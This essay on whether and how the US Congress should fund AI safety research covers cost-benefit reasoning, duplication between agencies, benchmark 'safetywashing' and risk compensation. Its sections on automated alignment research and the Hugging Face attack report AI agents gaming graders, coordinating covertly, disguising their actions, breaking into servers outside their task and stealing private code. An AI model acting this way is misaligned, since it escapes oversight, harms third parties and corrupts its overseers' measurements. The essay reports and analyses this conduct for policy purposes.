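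Congress already pays to study asteroid impacts, which are very unlikely in any given year but could kill nearly everyone. Officials justified the search for dangerous asteroids partly by weighing the expected damage against the cost of telescopes. In 2003, NASA scientists proposed finding 90 percent of the smaller but still devastating asteroids for $236 million over 20 years, or for $397 million in seven years with a telescope in space, according to Universe Today. Congress ordered a survey in 2005 and told NASA to recommend a method and a budget, according to a NASA report published by SpaceNews. An updated report in 2017 estimated the odds of impact and the loss of life for asteroids of different sizes and compared them with mission costs, according to the B612 Foundation's *A Look at the 2017 Updated Report on the Threat Posed by Near-Earth Objects*.

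Scientists could do this because asteroids follow known physical laws and past impacts left a record. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) cites the Moon's craters as evidence of what has also hit Earth. Small impacts are common enough to count, so researchers can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor add that data from nuclear tests help establish how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. New observations settle disagreements. In February 2025, astronomers put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth as high as 3 percent, then ruled out the danger once they knew its path better.

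*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that asteroid risk and AI risk differ in what people disagree about. Astronomers agree on how an asteroid would hit Earth but disagree about its path. AI researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, so the same new result can make one of them more worried and another less. A commenter objects that a sufficiently careful reasoner could settle the matter using present evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, which may be right, but appropriators have no such reasoner to consult.

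Funding was slow to follow good estimates. Chevalier notes that Congress left the 2005 survey largely unfunded at first and that serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015. By her rough count, the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defense from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it.

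She estimates that this work halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the country. Given the cost, that implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, far below the figure regulators use. That value is probably somewhat low, because she counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Excluding those smaller asteroids would raise it to about $1.2 million.

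Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. At her value of $0.75 million per life, a $100 million AI safety program would have to lower the chance of losing the entire US population by about 4 in 10 million to justify its cost, roughly 19 times the reduction required at the Transportation Department's value.

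## Whether public research duplicates or displaces private research

Federal AI safety research may add less than it seems to. Agencies may repeat work that companies or other agencies already do. Agencies may also hire researchers away from companies, so that public research grows only because private research shrinks.

### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication*, a guide for auditors and policymakers, defines three terms that people often confuse:

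- Fragmentation: more than one federal agency works in the same broad area.
- Overlap: several agencies or programs have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries.
- Duplication: two or more agencies or programs do the same things for the same beneficiaries.

Several agencies pay for federal AI safety research, but this fragmentation need not be wasteful, because the agencies can fund different work. An NSF grant for interpretability research at a university and a CAISI test of a model's hacking ability both fall under AI safety but have little else in common.

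CAISI and the Department of Energy overlap more, because both help test models for national security risks. But the department's nuclear weapons laboratories have expertise that NIST's staff lack, so the two could test the same model for different dangers.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, also works on AI security. Its work would duplicate CAISI's if both measured how well the same model breaks into computers and reported to the same officials, but would only overlap if the NSA used secret knowledge of military networks while CAISI tested attacks on commercial software. Congress could easily create wasteful duplication by passing both Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, which includes NSA reviews, and H.R. 9363, which includes voluntary CAISI tests. If nobody divided the work, a developer could face two federal tests of the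 same ability.

GAO's terms apply only to government programs, but it is also useful to ask who benefits from a company's work. A developer tests a model to decide what safeguards it needs, while CAISI tests it to tell the government how dangerous it is. These tests overlap but aren't duplicates, unless the developer gives the government its full results and the government has good reason to believe them.

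### What companies already have

AI companies have most of what safety research requires: the engineers who built the models, the computers to run them, and the models themselves, often months before release. An agency without these may spend much of its budget catching up and then find a flaw the developer has already fixed. Developers can also act on a finding the same day, whereas a university team has to publish its method and hope a developer uses it.

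Since 2026 companies have had another advantage, because they can set their own models to work on safety research.

### Automated alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to fix ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief). Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program.

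For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five standard tests, called benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

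The program scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance it closed. It combined the scores across benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 90, 60 and 0 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would average 50 percent, but its geometric mean would be zero.

The best methods reduced all ten problems. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

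Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to suggest methods for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven problems the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, against $150 an hour for a person. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one eight-hour human idea. (Neither figure includes the computers used for training.)

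The contest was uneven, however, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than these 28. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

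If that is right, it should change what Congress pays for. A grant to raise a model's score on an existing benchmark is hard to defend when a company can do the same for $960. A grant to build a benchmark for a problem that nobody can yet measure becomes more valuable, because without one the agents had no score to improve. The agents also depended on published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. That was a single run, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that open research makes private research more productive.

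Another of their experiments is more worrying for public laboratories because no university could have run it. It required an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had not released. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, retrained that version and in about 60 hours brought it to 65 percent on an automated safety audit. The released version scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

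Automated research works best where success is easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge. Even if no AI agent attempted sabotage, agents could produce convincing work that contains serious errors, and a developer could release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

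Chen and colleagues avoided most of this danger by choosing problems that already had benchmarks. Even so, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. Usually an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. The agents and the program that checked their code both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but this overlap is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work.

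### Repeating a test to check it

Scientists repeat each other's experiments to check the results. This is particularly important when a developer claims that its model is safe, because the developer earns money by releasing it.

Suppose a company's tests miss a dangerous ability in 10 of every 100 models that have it. If CAISI designs its own tests, which also miss 10 in 100, and the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, only 1 in 100 of these models would pass both. But if CAISI reruns the company's tests with the same tools, it will miss nearly the same 10. Rerunning the tests could reveal that a company lied about its results, but not that the tests themselves missed the ability.

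A third independent tester would reduce the misses from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, or 0.9 fewer per 100 models, compared with 9 fewer from CAISI's tests. So the argument for repetition is good for one or two outside testers who design their own methods, but it gets weaker quickly after that. A joint test by CAISI and UK AISI saves money, but it should count as only one check if they use the same methods.

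### Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of this argument, because the victim, the developer and outside researchers all investigated it.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Its staff had to analyze the evidence with a Chinese open model because the safeguards on leading Western models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

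In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, OpenAI used its records to trace the agents' behavior back to May, when they first left each other notes in a shared software library. It found that agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, spent six days inside OpenAI and wrote a single joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two organizations study the behavior of advanced AI. Their account and OpenAI's differ in what they cover:

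| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | May to July | Mostly July 7 to 13 |
| Main subject | How the agents got out, what they reached and how OpenAI responded | How the agents cooperated, why they joined in and what they hid |
| Causes in training | Examined | Outside the agreed scope |
| Safeguards and planned fixes | Described by OpenAI itself | Outside the agreed scope |
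| Cost to OpenAI | Its own investigation and outside advisers | No fee, but about $400,000 in free model use |

OpenAI's account included facts that reflected badly on the company. One of its teams had noticed agents using the message board in late May. On June 27, after a security alert, the staff on duty advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on admissions like these. OpenAI also reported that a certain kind of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and grading code, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The training then rewarded this behavior. Only a company with access to its own training records could have discovered this.

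The outside researchers reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, mostly in small tests of a technique for fooling the automated grader.

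OpenAI described agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, and also described the agents' preoccupation with the grader. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. The difference matters because a developer who thinks the agents were after the answers might just hide the answers better.

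Their independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any nonpublic information, though the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they noted. They could not question the main model. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their decisions while editing the report, but they stood by its conclusions.

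With OpenAI's cooperation, three researchers could produce a useful outside account without public money. A federal grant would not have given them the right to examine the model's training, but a law could. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the kind of access federal crash investigators have, by law if necessary. Congress can also make facts public by investigating an incident itself, without paying for any research. In September, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Hawley had opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI because Americans "deserve to know the details."

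Public money would matter more for a deeper investigation. METR wants outsiders to trace bad behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That could take weeks or months. A small organization may not have the staff to spare, and one that depends on a developer for $400,000 of computing has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Public funding could solve both problems, but only if the investigators also had access.

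### When more money only raises salaries

Public research can displace private research even if the two study different topics. Economists call this crowding out, and it can happen through salaries. If the number of qualified researchers is fixed, a government agency can hire one only by taking that person from another employer. Employers then bid against each other, so the extra funding raises salaries without increasing the amount of research.

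Suppose companies spend $200 million a year on 1,000 safety researchers who earn $200,000 each. The government then adds $20 million to hire more of them, and the companies keep their budgets the same. The result depends on how many new people higher pay attracts:

| When pay rises by 10 percent | New average salary | Public researchers | Company researchers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
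| Nobody new enters the field | $220,000 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| About 5 percent more people enter | $213,000 | 94 | 938 | 1,032 |
| People enter freely, so pay stays the same | $200,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

In the first row, the government gains 91 researchers and the companies lose 91. The public may still benefit if those researchers used to make one company's chatbot more obedient and now publish methods that everybody can use. But if they do the same work for a different employer, taxpayers have spent $20 million only to raise their pay. Companies could also increase their own budgets to keep their staff, and the government would then hire fewer than 91 people.

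Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American wage data. Most research spending pays salaries, and Goolsbee found that higher pay does little to increase the supply of research workers. He also found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in fields related to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, did not get the same raises, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column about his paper. This makes it less likely that pay was simply rising for all engineers.

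Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high because they overlook the rise in scientists' wages. If so, a program that seemed to have bought $10 million worth of extra research bought between $6.7 million and $7.7 million. Crowding out on that scale is expensive, but it leaves most of the benefit. He also found that federal funding hurts companies that receive none of it, since they too have to pay their scientists more.

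Goolsbee's result probably applies to AI safety in the short run, at least in narrow specialties. Training someone to find the circuits inside a large neural network takes years. If Congress suddenly gave interpretability research $100 million, much of the first year's money could go to higher pay for researchers already in the field.

There are also good reasons to expect a smaller effect than in Goolsbee's data:

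- The federal government was a huge employer of physicists and aeronautical engineers, but in AI the companies largely set the pay. The 34 positions that NIST requested for CAISI are unlikely to change it much.
- Salaries make up less of the cost. The three outside researchers at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing in six days, or some $22,000 per person per day, which is surely far more than their pay. Pay and benefits also make up less than a third of the increase requested for CAISI, though some of the research contracts would pay salaries too.
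- If automated researchers can do part of the work for $4 an hour, the supply of labor for that part is no longer fixed. The remaining shortage would be of people who can design benchmarks and judge research that has none.

Public research also affects private research in ways other than through wages. It can encourage private research by giving companies methods and benchmarks to build on, and economists who have studied other fields disagree about whether it displaces more private work than it attracts. Goolsbee's percentages are therefore not a reliable forecast for AI safety.

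Congress can reduce crowding out by increasing budgets gradually and paying to train new researchers. A sudden increase followed by a freeze would combine the disadvantages, since salaries would rise before many new people could finish their training, and the money might stop growing just as they looked for jobs. (Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, and growth then slowed.)

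### Dividing the work

GAO does not always recommend closing programs that overlap. In 2019 it advised agencies that coordinate research on quantum computing and synthetic biology to agree on roles and responsibilities and decide what outcomes they wanted. Similar advice would suit AI safety. If the NSA tested attacks that require secret knowledge, the Energy Department tested nuclear risks and CAISI handled the rest, developers would know which agency to go to, and the agencies would have less reason to repeat each other's tests.

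*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo from before the 2025 AI Action Plan, proposes a more ambitious plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and NSF would set shared priorities for all the agencies and publish a yearly survey of progress. DARPA and NSF would lead a consortium in which the government pays for staff and management, companies provide models and computing, and universities provide researchers. NSF would also run a fellowship for young researchers, costing about $40 million a year including grants.

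In response to the objection that companies will do this research anyway, the memo proposes concentrating on areas they are likely to neglect. These include basic research on how new abilities emerge in AI models and work on protecting AI systems from foreign governments, which may take years. The third area is what happens when many agents interact, because it is hard to say who is to blame when they cause harm. The memo warned that agents might coordinate covertly beyond human oversight, which is a fair description of what happened at OpenAI about a year after the Action Plan came out. OpenAI now has a strong reason to study the problem itself, so a list of neglected areas can go out of date quickly. A yearly survey would help keep the list current.

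Much of this could begin without a new appropriation. The Federation of American Scientists suggests agencies move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money to security and reliability. That share of the administration's fiscal 2027 request for AI at NSF would be roughly $33 million to $66 million, more than the whole request for CAISI. The money would come from other AI research, whose supporters would object.

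Shared priorities would help most with duplication between agencies. They would do little about salaries, although the fellowship could help by bringing new people into the field. Shared priorities could even do harm if every agency adopted the same theory of what might go wrong, because independent checks are valuable only when the people doing them think differently.

The consortium is the riskiest part of the plan. To encourage companies to join, the memo offers them "government-funded researchers working on their deployment challenges." The government would then be paying for the research that companies have the most reason to fund themselves. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, argues that the government should reward program managers for choosing socially useful projects, or at least not reward them for funding what companies would do without a subsidy. He thinks such a system would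 be difficult to run. In this case, one difficulty is that a project that solves a company's immediate problem is likely to succeed and make its manager look good.

Researchers who rely on a company for models and computing are also poorly placed to check its claims. The consortium would do better to support methods any developer could use, with Congress paying for independent tests from a separate budget.

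## Whether the money would buy good research

On November 2, 2023, NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee that the agency planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. A committee spokeswoman said in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that NIST had apparently held no competition and published no notice. Lawmakers grew more concerned when NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting about its new AI Safety Institute that month, or at a briefing for congressional staff in December.

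On December 14, six members of the committee wrote to NIST's director, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They were the committee's leaders, Lucas and Lofgren, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees, including Obernolte, Stevens and Foushee. They complained that AI safety researchers often disagree on basic definitions and that outside groups "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims." They also criticized NIST for not announcing a competitive process.

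The six did not name the groups, but two unnamed people familiar with the plan said that one was RAND, a large policy research organization. In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as research that had not gone through academic peer review. According to an updated version of the story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), RAND's spokeswoman replied that the committee had misrepresented the report and that it had passed RAND's usual checks, including peer review. Both sides could be right, because an organization that arranges its own peer review has more control over it than an author has over a journal's.

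Critics also objected to RAND's funding. That year it had received over $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy supports causes linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many members worry about AI catastrophes, and some researchers think they exaggerate the danger. Senior RAND staff had also contributed heavily to the executive order that gave NIST its new AI duties.

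The funding makes an open competition more important, though it doesn't show that RAND's research was wrong. Without a competition, nobody could tell whether NIST had picked the best group or the one with the best connections. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

Two months after the letter, Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren asked appropriators to give the institute $10 million, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). They wanted AI safety research, but they also wanted NIST to show that it could tell good research from bad.

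### Safety scores that measure general ability

Buying good research is difficult. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is.

The researchers started with 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of those tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relationship, and minus 100 percent means the reverse order.

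Here are some of the results. Higher scores always mean safer behavior.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
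| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first three benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

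This can happen without any dishonesty. For example, some researchers use the Brier score to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score penalizes the gap between the model's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose one model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and always states 60 percent confidence. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it scores 0.24. Another model answers 90 percent correctly and always states 100 percent confidence. It is overconfident, yet it scores 0.10 because it gets more answers right.

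A grant can go wrong in the same way. If NSF paid a university team to raise scores on TruthfulQA, the team could probably do it either by studying why models repeat misconceptions or by switching to a larger model halfway through. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, because researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to a funder.

The correlations Ren and colleagues report compare different models, however, and do not show that any particular method improved capability. A funder can avoid much of the problem by requiring a team to test the same model before and after applying its method, and to report any change in the model's general ability. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last, because researchers have dropped similar ones before. But a funding agency can make the rule a condition of payment, which gives the rule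 more force than a professional norm has.

A high correlation also doesn't mean the problem is unimportant. A truthful model is safer than one that misleads people, but companies will probably improve truthfulness anyway as they build more capable models. Public money should do more good on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, which in these tests included sycophancy and knowledge of weapons.

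### What newer studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly confirmed the result with 53 models and 56 capability and safety benchmarks. In four areas (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior), safety rankings were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another. One bias benchmark includes this question: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Scores on this benchmark were more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests.

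Refusal was an exception. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones, so a team paid to raise the refusal score could do so by making a model useless.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper by five independent researchers, describes an even easier way to get a good score on the benchmark R-Judge. The benchmark asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's behavior are unsafe. Its main score combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are correct. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, better than five of the 21 models with valid results.

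Whether the benchmark measured capability depended on the scoring. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with a general knowledge test, while the share of safe records that a model correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. Wang and colleagues treat their work as exploratory, and an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks disappeared when they expanded the sample from seven models to 18. Even so, two honest reviewers could read the same grant report and disagree about whether the money had improved safety.

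More capable models are not reliably safer. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out long tasks on computers, safety generally rose with capability, but some models still acted on unverified assumptions. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models deal with human rights in everyday situations. On that test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

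These newer results strengthen the case for paying for safety research, because companies cannot count on models becoming safer as they become more capable. They also make it harder to verify what the money achieved. The lawmakers' complaint about definitions has held up well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that the field still overlooked methods that safety engineers had developed over decades.

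### Money from people who cannot judge the work

Some alignment researchers would prefer no public money at all. In an online debate about an imaginary $100 billion a year for alignment, one of them argued that a flood of uninformed money would ruin the field:

1. Politicians cannot judge alignment research, so they fund it for political reasons or defer to recognized experts.
2. People start projects that are about alignment in name only, and these soon make up more than 90 percent of the field.
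3. The typical researcher, not the best one, determines which ideas spread and who gets the next grant.
4. Newcomers learn from weak work, and good researchers have trouble finding one another.

The critic compared this to cancer research. Cancer drugs fail in clinical trials more often than other drugs, and the critic thought a tenfold cut in funding might leave the benefits roughly unchanged. Clinical trials eventually show which cancer drugs work, but alignment researchers have no equivalent, so bad projects could survive much longer.

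Others drew the opposite lesson from cancer research. One person replied that even a wasteful system with thousands of researchers produces more than 300 perfectly coordinated people could. Someone else pointed out that private funders of AI safety rarely study a proposal's technical details, and often rely on superficial signs of quality too.

Universities are a more encouraging comparison, since they support a lot of specialized research that politicians do not understand. One participant credited France's strength in pure mathematics to its many secure, publicly funded posts. But mathematicians can check a proof, while an alignment paper can contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with how real AI systems behave. Machine learning may be a better comparison. It is a large field with plenty of public funding, and it makes progress because researchers can run experiments. The critic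 replied that alignment researchers would then crowd into problems with easy experiments and neglect the most dangerous ones.

This last point is persuasive, and the trouble with safety benchmarks supports it. But the whole argument depends heavily on the size of the budget. The hypothetical $100 billion is 1,000 times what Obernolte wanted for CAISI and about 3,700 times what the administration requested. Either of those smaller sums could distort a small specialty such as interpretability, but neither is likely to swamp all of AI safety. Politicians can also set a budget and leave the choice of projects to an agency, which then needs people who understand the work.

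The critic also made a more modest claim, that a big injection of uninformed money would achieve at most a tenth of what simple multiplication suggests. If that were true of a $100 million program, the program could still be worthwhile, but for it to break even, its supporters would have to start by estimating that it would reduce the risk of a national catastrophe by about 2 in 10 million, rather than 2 in 100 million.

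### How safety research can do harm

The same critic expected public funding to do more harm than good, because some of it would speed up capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabeled data. It can make models more robust and easier to monitor, but also more accurate and efficient in general.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways in which support for alignment could backfire:

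- It may advance capabilities more than safeguards.
- It may make people believe that a system is safer than it is.
- It may make a system safe enough for a developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else.
- It may make a system more obedient to somebody who wants to misuse it.

An early version of GPT-4 shows why obedience is not enough. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful but had not yet trained it to be harmless. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. (Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release this version.)

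The risk of a premature release is less obvious. Suppose a developer can release either a cautious version of a model or a more powerful one that would earn an extra $600 million. An accident would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. Without new safety research, the chance of an accident is 1 percent for the cautious version and 10 percent for the powerful one. The powerful version would therefore add 9 percentage points of risk, which would cost the developer $900 million on average, so it releases the cautious one. Now suppose public research reduces both risks by the same proportion:

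| Reduction in both risks | Risk of cautious version | Risk of powerful version | Developer's added expected loss from the powerful version | Version released | Actual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 10% | $900 million | Cautious | 1% |
| 30 percent | 0.7% | 7% | $630 million | Cautious | 0.7% |
| 50 percent | 0.5% | 5% | $450 million | Powerful | 5% |
| 90 percent | 0.1% | 1% | $90 million | Powerful | 1% |
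| 95 percent | 0.05% | 0.5% | $45 million | Powerful | 0.5% |

Research that makes each version twice as safe increases the actual risk fivefold, because the developer switches to a riskier version. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after getting better brakes.

Competition often makes this problem worse, though it can also occur without competition, according to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) built the app, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, for exploring how developers in a race respond to safety breakthroughs.

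However, a developer that is already taking the larger risk has less room to respond to safety research by taking more risk. Suppose a rival's progress makes the powerful version worth an extra $1 billion instead of $600 million. The developer would then release it even without new research, so research that halved the risk would lower it from 10 percent to 5. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, similarly finds that among rival countries, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safer technology when the rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest kind.

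This may describe some AI developers today. A partial fix might lead OpenAI to release the model it shelved in September, even if the model still wasn't safe enough for the public. But these economic models leave out a great deal. In a discussion of *Notes on risk compensation*, its author stresses that it aims to explain the logic of the effect, not to argue that the effect occurs in any particular field. Nobody appears to have measured the effect among AI developers, so it is a reason for caution but not a good reason to cancel the research.

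The remedy is to change the developer's incentives. If the developer in the example had to pay all $100 billion in damages, it would choose the cautious version in every row except the last, where the powerful one is worth the risk. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that regulators can block a release that is too dangerous. They also want funders to ask outside experts how a project might backfire, and to consider restricting findings that could speed up capabilities to groups working to reduce risk. Restricting findings would sacrifice some of the openness that justifies public funding. They still expect public support for alignment to be very beneficial if funders take these precautions.

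Subsidizing computing for developers needs similar care. In the economic model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. A grant to study a model's failures is therefore more likely to improve safety than a general subsidy for the company that built it.

### Political selection at NSF

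Even an agency with excellent reviewers may not get to follow their advice. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz published a report attacking thousands of NSF grants as ideological, many of them because they promoted diversity. The following April, under the Trump administration, NSF began canceling grants. The first round ended more than 400, and a second followed a week later, according to AIP's *The Week of April 28, 2025* (2025). A crowdsourced list at that point included more than 500 canceled grants, with the largest share for science education.

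Whether any AI safety grants were among them is unconfirmed. Safety was clearly not the main target, but even a complete list would not settle the question, because NSF does not label most of its safety grants. The answer would also depend on how AI safety is defined. Ren and colleagues include research on bias, and a project on racial bias in AI was much more exposed to this kind of attack than one on jailbreaks.

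A rule proposed in 2026 would let officials block a grant for promoting "anti-American values" or for failing to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities," Physics Today reported. The rule would also let agencies end a grant at any time if it no longer matched their priorities.

Whether the White House already interferes is disputed. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to Dir. Kratsios on OSTP Initiative* (2026) accused Kratsios's office of absorbing hundreds of millions of dollars that Congress had appropriated for NSF. Kratsios had testified that political officials in his office did not review NSF's grant approvals. When a lawmaker asked about missing NSF money, he said he was not familiar with the details and spoke of directing research money toward "grand challenges," according to FedScoop.

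Political selection of grants could help AI safety for now, since the administration's AI Action Plan recommended research on interpretability and control. But a doctoral student needs about five years to finish a degree, longer than a presidential term. A university that may lose a grant at any time has good reason to prefer short projects and to describe them in terms the current administration favors.

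### Reviewers, managers and prizes

Congress can influence how agencies choose research as well as how much they spend. The three main methods have different weaknesses:

| Method | What it helps prevent | What it invites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants with peer review | Awards to well-connected but weak applicants | Familiar ideas and fashionable labels |
| Program managers with discretion | Committees that reject unusual ideas | Favoritism and one person's mistakes |
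| Prizes for defined results | Payment for work that fails | Gaming of the test |

Open competition with peer review would have addressed most of the lawmakers' complaints about RAND. Outside scientists compare the proposals, and applicants have to explain their methods and evidence. But if most people in a field share a mistaken idea of what matters, they will repeat it in their reviews. The AI safety field is small enough that many qualified reviewers know the applicants or have the same funders. Peer review also offers only limited protection from politics, because reviewers just advise the agency, which makes the decision.

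A program manager at an agency like DARPA can back an idea that a committee would find strange. The manager can also stop a project that has turned into capability research, which a reviewer who read the proposal a year earlier usually cannot do. Such discretion works only if the manager understands the subject and has no stake in who wins the awards. Its main drawback is that outsiders may not be able to see the reasons for a choice, as they could not when NIST chose the two groups in its 2023 plan. Publishing the reasons for each award and the manager's financial ties would solve part of this problem at little cost.

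A prize program doesn't have to judge proposals, but somebody still has to define success. If NIST offered $1 million for a score above 0.68 on R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" would win. A better contest would give every team the same model to improve, score the results on hidden tests, and disqualify methods that make the model refuse harmless requests. Another laboratory would then repeat the winning result.

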